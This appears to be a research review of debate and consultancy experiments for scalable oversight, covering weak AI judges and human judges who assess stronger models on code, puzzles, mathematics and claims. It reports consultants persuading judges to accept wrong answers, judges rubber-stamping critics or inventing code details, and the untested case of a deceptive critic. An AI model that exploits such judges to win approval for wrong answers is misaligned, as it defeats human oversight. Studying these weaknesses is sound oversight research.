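Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate by reusing transcripts from ordinary consultancy and debate. They checked which answer Pro 1.5 gave to each question on its own. For open consultancy, they kept only the transcripts in which the consultant's assigned side matched that answer. For open debate, they kept all the transcripts and labelled the debater whose side matched as the protagonist. The judge's overall accuracy is therefore the same in open debate as in ordinary debate.

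Pro 1.5 chose the right answer to 88% of the extractive questions, 84% of the closed ones and 71% of those with images. At such rates, a judge can look accurate by accepting whatever the consultant argues for. The table compares an invented judge who does this, the follower, with an invented sceptic, who catches half of the consultant's mistakes but also rejects some right answers. The consultant is assumed to be right on 84 of 100 questions. The last column shows how accurate the judges would be if a coin toss decided the consultant's side and they accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

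| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy, open consultancy | Accuracy, assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 84 of 84 | 0 of 16 | 84% | 50% |
| Sceptic | 71 of 84 | 8 of 16 | 79% | 67% |

The follower wins when the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, but loses when a coin flip decides. It would be useless as a source of training rewards because it would give the consultant the full reward for every answer, including the 16 wrong ones.

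The real judges behaved somewhat like the follower in open consultancy. In every group of tasks, they agreed with the consultant at least as often as with the protagonist in open debate. They were a little more accurate with consultancy when the model had chosen the right answer, but much more accurate with debate when it had chosen a wrong one, because the opponent gave them a reason to reject it.

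Overall accuracy partly hid this advantage. On the extractive tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did better with consultancy. A researcher who looked only at these averages might prefer open consultancy, even though judges accept more of the model's mistakes under it.

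The first version of these results understated how well open consultancy did. Fabien Roger, who had proposed the method a few months earlier, commented that weak judges would have scored higher in the published results if they had simply trusted the consultant. His comment prompted Kenton and colleagues to check their code, and they found that they had selected transcripts by the weak judge's answer instead of the consultant's. After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as Pro 1.5 answering alone, as one would expect if they mostly followed it.

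Two features of the design limit the comparison. First, the questions that Pro 1.5 gets wrong are probably harder than average, and judges accepted wrong answers more often in open than in assigned consultancy. Second, the opponent in open debate had to disagree even when the protagonist was right. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose freely, even if they agree, as in the 2018 proposal.

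### Is assigned consultancy an unfair baseline?

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, objected to how debate papers use assigned consultancy. He argued that researchers looking for the best way to get answers from an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best simple alternative. Assigned consultancy isn't that alternative, because nobody who wanted an answer would ask an expert to defend a side chosen at random.

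In his version, training rewards the consultant for how convincing the judge finds its answer and justification. After training, the consultant's choice is the final answer, without a judge. Suppose the best argument for the right answer would leave the judge 70% sure of it, and the best argument for the wrong answer would leave the judge 60% sure of that one. In assigned consultancy, a judge that accepts anything above 50% will always agree with the consultant and be right half the time. In his version, a consultant that has learned what convinces this judge will choose the right answer every time, even if it is only maximizing its reward.

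Roger argued that open consultancy could sometimes beat debate as well. If a judge's reactions are very noisy, the better argument may win only slightly more than half of debates. A consultant that can't predict the noise does best by choosing the side that is more convincing on average, so training can average out the noise. Open consultancy also lets a model work through a long calculation before it takes a side. A debater with an assigned answer has less reason to start an honest calculation, since half the time the result will support its opponent.

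One debate researcher replied under the post that random assignment was meant to help measure how much useful information the judge gets from each protocol. When a judge can already do well by deferring to the model, any protocol has little room to show an effect. Starting both protocols at 50% makes the difference easier to see. The researcher added that training for debate would also reward a model for choosing answers that win, so the fair comparison for open consultancy is a debate in which the model picks its own side. Roger accepted that assigned consultancy is useful for testing whether debate works as intended, which is a narrower question than whether it is the best method.

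Akbir Khan, the first author of the 2024 QuALITY study, disputed that the right answer is usually more convincing when one side speaks alone. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either. In a debate, each side can attack the other's argument, and the judge has to choose between them. If the percentages in the example above were reversed, a trained consultant would choose the wrong answer every time, while assigned consultancy would still be right half the time.

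Roger agreed that debate will probably work better with very capable models, but thought that only experiments could show when this begins to matter. The DeepMind results don't settle the question, because nobody trained the consultant to be convincing, and it argued for the answer it picked as correct. When Roger asked about taking the consultant's choice as the final answer, Kenton and colleagues replied that they use the judge's verdict to learn what feedback the consultant would receive in training.

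### Debates about school mathematics

A month after the DeepMind study, Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024) described a second test that hid no information from the judges, in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*. For each of 100 GSM8K problems, they generated a wrong answer with a false proof, so that a judge could choose between two answers. The judges were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Seven models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took part as debaters in single-round debates.

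The results resembled DeepMind's. Debate was slightly better than assigned consultancy but did not consistently beat direct answering, and more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. This makes it less likely that the weak results on closed tasks were specific to the Gemini models or DeepMind's questions.

The lack of a link between persuasiveness and accuracy is harder to interpret, because the ratings bore little relation to mathematical ability. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last of the seven debaters. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked it sixth, and GPT-4o ranked itself fifth and GPT-3.5 Turbo first. A model that argues weakly when assigned a false answer will lose many debates even if it is good at mathematics, though the post doesn't establish that this caused GPT-4o's low rankings.

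Some judges also seemed to favour models from their own family. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with itself, and Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 13B. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, but neither Llama judge did. These preferences make a debater's rating depend heavily on which model is judging, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean better arguments.

The same three researchers used GSM8K again in 2025, applying their measure of how much more a protocol rewards honesty than lying. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used 100 questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 as debaters, some of them with a calculator. This time, debate did better than every alternative, including direct answering. Honesty's advantage also grew when the debaters were more persuasive.

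Consultancy did worst, giving honesty less of an advantage than either direct answering or a simpler protocol in which the judge read one argument and asked no questions. The researchers suspect that questioning the consultant made GPT-4o mini easier to manipulate, since each reply gave the consultant another chance to persuade it. If so, assigned consultancy may be a weak baseline for a reason besides the random assignment of the answer the consultant defends, and some of debate's lead over it in other experiments may come from the judge's conversation with the consultant.

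Debate beat direct answering in the 2025 experiment, but the new measure alone doesn't explain why. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side is honest, so the measure effectively scores the judge's own probabilities. Those probabilities improved after debate in 2025, while accuracy had not consistently improved in 2024. The later experiment used a different judge and newer debaters, and it also counted changes in confidence that didn't change the chosen answer. With one judge and 100 questions, it can't show which of these differences mattered.

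## Debate on code, logic and mathematics with nothing hidden from the judge

The judges in DeepMind's 2024 test always chose between a right answer and a wrong one, whereas a model in training writes its own answer, which may be right or wrong. In 2026, a small group of researchers ran experiments closer to training, using newer models and tasks whose answers a computer can check. Their first results were mostly negative, but a second set three months later was mostly positive.

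### Two confident debaters can both be wrong

In February, Elasky and Nakasako tested GPT-5-mini with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B as judge. The tasks were Python programming problems from BigCodeBench, which come with automatic tests, and puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which a solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In some debates, two models each wrote an answer and argued about both. In others, one model wrote an answer and another criticised it. When there were two answers, the judge could rule both right or both wrong. In the matching consultancies, the models defended their own answers without any exchange.

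The researchers ran 16 comparisons, covering every combination of the two tasks, two pairs of models, one or two answers, and a single speech or the best of four. Judges were less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 comparisons, about as accurate in four, and more accurate in one. Judges who saw the answers but no speeches did as well or better in nearly every condition.

The worst failure came in programming debates over two GPT-5-mini answers. The judge, GPT-5-nano, accepted 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% with no speeches. When both answers were wrong, its verdicts were correct 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge that sees two models answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

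Some of those "wrong" answers may have been right. For their May paper, Elasky and colleagues reviewed all 1,140 BigCodeBench problems and found ambiguous instructions, flawed tests or similar faults in 646. One problem requires a series with a value for each day in a range, including the first and last days. For 1 to 10 January, that is 10 values, but the test accepts only 9. Both debaters wrote programs that produced 10, the judge accepted both, and the scoring counted this as a mistake. The researchers had already repaired some faulty problems for the February study, but they now attribute the 90% figure to faults in the problems and tests, not to debate itself.

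An ARC-AGI answer is right only if it matches the target grid exactly, so faulty tests can't explain the results there. When the judge heard arguments about one GPT-5-mini answer, it was right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. In the only comparison that debate won, choosing the best of four speeches raised the debate figure to 80.1% and lowered the consultancy figure to 75.0%.

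### One answer and a critic who may agree

The researchers abandoned debates over two answers because the judge scored each debater on its own answer, which gave the debaters little reason to engage with each other. In May, they reported on five new pairs of models. The answer model writes a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether to agree with it. Both then write two rounds of speeches, without seeing each other's speech from the same round. Finally, the judge calls the answer right or wrong.

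The main baseline is two rounds of open consultancy, and the other is answer-only grading. The researchers reused the same answers across protocols wherever they could, so that differences in score would come from what the judge had read.

The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how many more points of macro-F1 the judge scored with debate than with consultancy.

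| Answer model and critic | Judge | Task | Answer model solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
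| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped three judges and had no measurable effect on the other two. The larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, so the pairs that debate helped gained between 7 and 16 points.

Dropping the two-answer format doesn't explain the change since February. Eight of the February comparisons already used a single answer and a critic, and debate did worse in five of them. The models, prompts and problems also changed, and nobody has tested their effects separately.

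### The critic has to be a better judge than the judge

The difference in solve rates doesn't predict which judges gain from debate. It is 8.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and 8.7 for the gpt-oss pair, but of these two only the Qwen judge gained. The smaller Qwen pair differs by 13.2 points, and its judge gained nothing. The Gemini and Opus pairs have the largest differences and their judges did gain, but they worked on a different task.

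Whether a model checks answers better than it solves problems doesn't predict the result either. The answer models solved 60–74% of problems alone and correctly classified 76–91% of answers when acting as checkers. All five pairs had this advantage, including the two that gained nothing.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does in answer-only grading (a positive critic-judge gap), and the judge must check what the critic says. The table shows each critic's macro-F1, calculated from the paper's counts of the critic's right and wrong decisions, beside its judge's scores.

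| Pair | Critic | Judge, answer only | Critic-judge gap | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.856 | 0.661 | +0.195 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.898 | 0.719 | +0.179 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.741 | 0.621 | +0.120 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.731 | 0.789 | −0.058 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.735 | 0.729 | +0.006 | 0.739 |

The gpt-oss critic was better at programming than its judge but worse at recognising wrong programs. It agreed with more than half of the wrong answers it read.

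The critic-judge gap separates the successful pairs from the others, though partly as a matter of arithmetic. If a judge ends up about as accurate as the critic, its gain over answer-only grading must be about the size of the gap. The gap is still useful because a developer can calculate it from a small set of labelled answers before running any debates. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, so they call the relationship a hypothesis, and they note that it may partly reflect general capability.

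### Checking or rubber-stamping

One programming problem shows how a critic can help a judge who is able to check. The program must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, when every other node hangs directly from the root. The proposed program rejected only sums below n. On its own, the judge traced the sample inputs and one easy case, then accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge worked it out again, tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum could not be less than 5, and rejected the program.

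In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly objected that a program printed 4 instead of 1 when n was 0. The judge made a table of test cases in which it claimed that the program had a special rule for n = 0. No such rule existed, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The researchers measured how common this behaviour was by having Claude Opus read samples of the judges' reasoning and record whether each judge had checked anything itself, for example by tracing the code or testing a rule against the examples. The table covers only correct verdicts.

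| Pair | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two unsuccessful judges checked less when a critic was present. Each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 points, and no person verified Claude's labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is much too large to be sampling error. In these five pairs, the judges who checked less were also the ones whose critics had nothing to add, so the experiment can't show whether a careless judge would waste a good critic's advice or whether a careful judge could gain from a poor critic.

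In June, the researchers rewrote their forum post about the study, *When does debate help a weak judge*, and took a less favourable view of the judges. They wrote that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic being better at classifying answers, and that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping". Their evidence was the judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly. For the larger Qwen pair, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The corresponding figures were 0.903 and 0.564 for gpt-oss, and 0.775 and 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pair.

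This is hard to reconcile with the 98% rate of checking for the larger Qwen judge, which had the biggest fall in recall of the three. The judge may write out a check but still reach whatever conclusion the critic suggested. Looking only at correct verdicts would hide this, because following a good critic usually gives the correct verdict. However, the fall in recall doesn't prove that judges copy critics, since the questions that critics get wrong are probably harder for judges too.

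Some judges clearly did more than copy the critic's verdicts. In one ARC-AGI-2 debate, the critic objected that the proposed grid repeated the input pattern, but then dropped the point. The judge, Opus 4.5, returned to the objection, confirmed that the pattern appeared only once in each example output, and rejected the answer. The gpt-oss judge rarely checked anything, yet it scored higher after debate than its critic, which would not happen if it had just adopted the critic's verdicts. A better test, which the researchers have not reported, would give the judge a correct critique and a misleading one for the same answer.

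### Which mistakes debate removes

A wrongful rejection does less harm in training than a false endorsement because it only withholds a reward. The table gives both errors as percentages of all verdicts, with false endorsements first.

| Pair | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
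| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

Compared with consultancy, debate cut false endorsements by 7 to 10 points in the three successful pairs, with almost no effect on wrongful rejections. Elasky and colleagues treat this as their most important result for training.

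For the Opus pair, whether debate led the judge to accept fewer wrong answers depends on the baseline. It accepted slightly more after debate than when it saw only the answer, so its improvement over answer-only grading came entirely from accepting right answers it would otherwise have rejected. Opus 4.5 solves few of these puzzles and tends to reject correct solutions until a model explains them. A consultant's explanation removed most of the wrongful rejections but made the judge accept many more wrong answers. Adding the critic prevented about a third of those wrongful acceptances.

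Critics also made mistakes, mostly by agreeing with wrong answers. They objected to a right answer in less than 2% of puzzle debates and between 3.0% and 10.7% of code debates. A critic can make a convincing false objection by tracing a program incorrectly, whereas a false claim about a puzzle can be checked against several examples.

### A stronger judge or a simpler prompt shrinks the gain

The researchers also kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen pair and changed only the judge. They replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, and tried a simpler prompt with each model. The simpler prompt left out the original instructions to work through an example, distrust the answer model's defence, find a concrete failing input before rejecting an answer, and accept the answer if in doubt.

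| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

The judge's score after debate hardly changed, but debate became less useful because the judge's score without a critic rose. Using a stronger judge removed about three quarters of the gain from debate, which is good evidence that the capability gap matters when the task and the arguments stay the same. However, rewriting the prompt removed about half of the gain without changing either model.

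The original instructions seem to have encouraged the weaker judge to invent faults. In one debate, both the answer model and the critic correctly described how a program worked. The judge rejected the program, claiming that an index of −1 would make it overwrite the last item in a list, although the line above prevented this. However, the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores under every protocol, partly because the software could not read some verdicts. Debate still brought no gain for that pair.

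Debate's advantage on code doesn't come just from giving the judge more text to read. When the researchers added a second consultant that defended its own answer, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the smaller one got worse.

### The critic's first message is enough

To measure the value of the later speeches, the researchers had the judge decide after reading only the answer and the critic's opening. In the three successful pairs, this verdict matched the one after the full debate 94–99% of the time, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly. For the smaller Qwen pair, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but did not make the judge more accurate overall. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from extra rounds.

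A single critique is also cheaper than a full debate. For the larger Qwen pair, a critique cost about 2 cents per problem once the answer existed, compared with 6 cents for a full debate and 1.6 cents for answer-only grading.

Later speeches could still matter when a model learns from the judge's verdicts. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated such training with best-of-N selection and found that adding a rebuttal improved the selected answers on code and puzzles but worsened them on formal mathematical proofs.

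### Mathematics and the choice of baseline

The original version of *When does debate help a weak judge* explained that the researchers left out mathematics because their models often reached the right final answer through invalid steps, even on olympiad problems published only a few months earlier. A critic who correctly points out an invalid step in such a solution may lead the judge to reject an answer that the answer key counts as right.

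In June, they added mathematics anyway. They used three sets of competition problems and corrected many of the answers in one set. The table gives the macro-F1 scores for all eight combinations of models and task, and debate's advantage over each baseline in points.

| Task and pair | Debate | Full consultancy | Answer only | Gain over consultancy | Gain over answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
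| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 | 14.0 | 18.7 |
| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 | 14.1 | 17.2 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 | 15.5 | 4.9 |
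| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 | 6.4 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 3.4 | −5.0 |

For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, debate's gain is about 15 points over full consultancy but only 5 over answer-only grading. This judge did almost 11 points worse with the consultant's speeches than with no speeches, so about two thirds of debate's apparent gain over consultancy comes from avoiding that damage. Consultancy also hurt the other two judges on mathematics. The researchers read the transcripts and found that consultants had persuaded judges to accept far more wrong answers.

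The researchers count five of the eight combinations as successes for debate. One of these is gpt-oss on mathematics, where the judge would have done just as well reading the answer alone. Compared with answer-only grading, debate improved results for the three more capable pairs on every task they attempted, and for the two weaker pairs on none. The idea that debate needs a judge of some minimum ability fits this comparison better than it fits the comparison with consultancy.

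Comparing a protocol with consultancy shows what a critic adds when the answer model will argue for its answer anyway. For a developer choosing how to reward a model, the comparison with answer-only grading is more relevant, because answer-only grading is the simplest alternative and takes the fewest resources. If a protocol beats consultancy but not answer-only grading, that developer has no reason to add a critic.

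### Does macro-F1 favour debate?

A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that random guessing can produce different F1 scores, and was particularly worried about the comparison with consultancy. A consultant makes the judge accept more answers, so debate could score higher on macro-F1 even if both sets of verdicts were random.

In reply, the researchers calculated how large this effect would be for the larger Qwen pair on code. The judge accepted 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. A judge accepting answers at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487. The difference between those scores accounts for about one point of the 14-point gain.

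They also recalculated the results with Youden's J and balanced accuracy, which avoid this problem. Debate's advantage over consultancy remained significant in all five combinations they count as successes.

| Task and pair | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in balanced accuracy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 14.0 | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
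| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 14.1 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 15.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

The reply answers the objection for code and puzzles. On mathematics, though, the larger Qwen pair gains 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 6.3 in balanced accuracy and 2.5 in accuracy. Macro-F1 rises steeply when a judge that accepts nearly every answer starts to reject a few more wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts all 80 but rejects only 2 of the 20 wrong ones. If it rejected 5 of the wrong ones instead, its accuracy would rise by 3 points, its balanced accuracy by 7.5 and its macro-F1 by almost 12.

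The choice of measure can even change which judge ranks higher. Collot and colleagues compared two judges looking for safety violations, which made up 8.3% of their examples. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and the second caught 57%, but the second raised fewer false alarms. The first judge scored higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75), and the second scored higher on macro-F1 (0.71 to 0.68).

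The researchers published the alternative measures only for the comparison with consultancy. For code and puzzles, the error counts in the May paper imply that debate also beat answer-only grading by roughly 14 to 17 points of balanced accuracy in the three successful pairs. They have not published the same counts for mathematics, where the choice of baseline matters most.

### A critic with no reason to mislead

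The same commenter argued that a critic that is free to agree is part of a "scaffolded grader", a judge with an extra step of analysis, and that this setup is not a debate in the sense that matters for scalable oversight. The 2018 proposal relied on two opponents that each try to win. Here, the prompts for the programming tasks described a collaborative review in which both models could succeed, so neither had to argue against its own assessment.

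The researchers agreed that their debates were not adversarial. They had let the critic agree because forcing it to attack right answers would put debate at an unfair disadvantage against open consultancy. They plan to train models both with opposed rewards and with a mixed scheme. In the mixed scheme, one model gains and the other loses when they disagree, neither gains when they agree, and both lose if they agree on a wrong answer.

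On code, adopting the larger Qwen critic's verdict would have scored 0.856, slightly better than the judge's 0.833 after a full debate. If critics were always honest, a developer might not need the weaker judge. The judge is there because a stronger model may have learned to deceive. These experiments didn't include a critic that was trying to deceive, which limits what the results can show.

Another commenter pointed out that every judge came from the same family as its critic. Related models might understand each other's arguments more easily, which would make debate look more useful than it is between unrelated models. They might also overlook the same errors, in which case a critic from another family could help more. The researchers thought the second effect was more likely, and Lu and colleagues had earlier found support for this view: judges accept more wrong answers from their own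 family. The researchers said they would test critics and judges from different families, but the June results include only pairs from the same family.

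## Human judges and weaker AI judges given the same debates

Researchers often use a weak model as the judge because human judges are slow and expensive. To find out whether the model's verdicts indicate how people would judge, they need people and models to judge the same debates. Carro and colleagues did this in an experiment published in October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of every debate, and only the judge changed. The judges were 507 people recruited online, five proprietary models and three small open models.

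### One hundred claims about little-known technology

The questions cover ten technologies and discoveries that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, 3D-printed organs, exascale supercomputers and images of black holes. For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten matching pairs of specific statements. On supersonic aircraft, the false general statement is that nobody has built one that flies reliably. One specific pair is about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights were not viable. Someone who believes the false general statement will tend to pick the false specific one too. No subject expert checked the statements.

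The debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 100 words per speech. They had no source text to quote, so a judge could check their claims only against memory. They could not concede, and each had to argue consistently from its side's general statement. In the debate on supersonic policy, one debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that the American ban kept it off profitable routes across the country. The other argued that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and that a government cannot ban something that does not exist.

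Each participant first chose between the two general statements, which showed whether their belief about the topic was right. They then chose between the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read one debate, and in most conditions answered the same specific question again. Carro and colleagues kept the groups with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal in size, removing responses at random when needed. This kept accuracy before the debate fairly close to 50%, so it could rise or fall.

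### People improved after debate but not after consultancy

In the main result, accuracy among 92 of the 507 participants rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. McNemar's test, which compares those two counts, gave a p-value of 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons.

Another 80 people questioned an assigned consultant. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% (p = 1.0); 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than after debate (58 to 68).

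The true gain from debate is probably smaller than 16 points. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before a group discussion, and they gained 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points with a margin of error of about 5.

Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. The difference between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Comparing changes in accuracy instead puts debate ahead by about 19 points, with a margin of error of about 17. The evidence that debate improved people's answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did better than consultancy.

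Accuracy rose most among people who started with a false general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who started with a true one. Neither change was significant by itself, and the first group still chose the false statement more than half the time. Another 89 participants read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time (95% interval 49% to 67%), so it is unclear whether reading the debate helped them judge the second claim.

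Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. They put people who had read the same debate into groups of three, and the majority verdict went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it (p = 0.028). Weighting votes by confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy, whether people talked to one another (63.0% to 62.2%) or one person talked to two models (54.3% to 57.1%). Among AI judges, panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, while discussion among seven judges drawn from different models raised it from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those seven judges also had varied demographic personas, so the benefit could come from the mix of models or the mix of personas.

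### Eight models judged the debates

The models judged each debate twice, once with the honest debater's speeches first and once with them second. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no initial belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 | 0.044 |
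| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | below 0.01 |

Carro and colleagues conclude in their title that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not. In the table, one model's accuracy clearly rose, another's clearly fell, and chance could explain the other six changes. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model they also tested with a consultant, and its accuracy fell there too, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041).

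### Most models had little room to improve

A judge who starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points, while one who starts at 41% can gain 59. It is fairer to compare how often each judge corrected a wrong answer and how often it abandoned a right one. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages. The paper does not break down the small models' changes in this way.

| Judge | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
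|---|---|---|
| People | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Four of the five proprietary models corrected their mistakes about as often as people did, or more often, and they switched away from right answers less often. If a group of people had started at 85% accuracy and switched at the same rates as the 92 participants, their accuracy would have fallen to about 81%. At those rates, debate helps only judges who start below about 77%.

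This comparison is rough because no model had more than 30 wrong answers to correct, and each debate counts twice, once for each order. The few claims that a strong model gets wrong may also be unusual. Even so, the contrast between people and the proprietary models seems to come mostly from how accurate they were before the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 is the exception, since it corrected only about half as large a share of its mistakes as people did.

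The small open models are different. If Gemma-3-4B had switched at the same rates as people, it would have gone from 72.3% to about 74%, but it fell to 47.5%.

### Order and instructions

Much of Gemma's fall comes from the order of the speeches. It was right 67.7% of the time when the honest debater came first and 27.3% when the honest debater came second. It therefore sided with the first speaker about 70% of the time, and honesty made almost no difference. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.3% and 42.4% in the two orders, so it also favoured the first speaker but could still tell the honest debater from the dishonest one to some extent. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect when tested with implanted beliefs.

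The direction of this bias varies between experiments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that the second speaker has an advantage when debaters take turns. Presenting each debate in both orders cancels the bias on average, but a judge like Gemma then has little other basis for its decisions.

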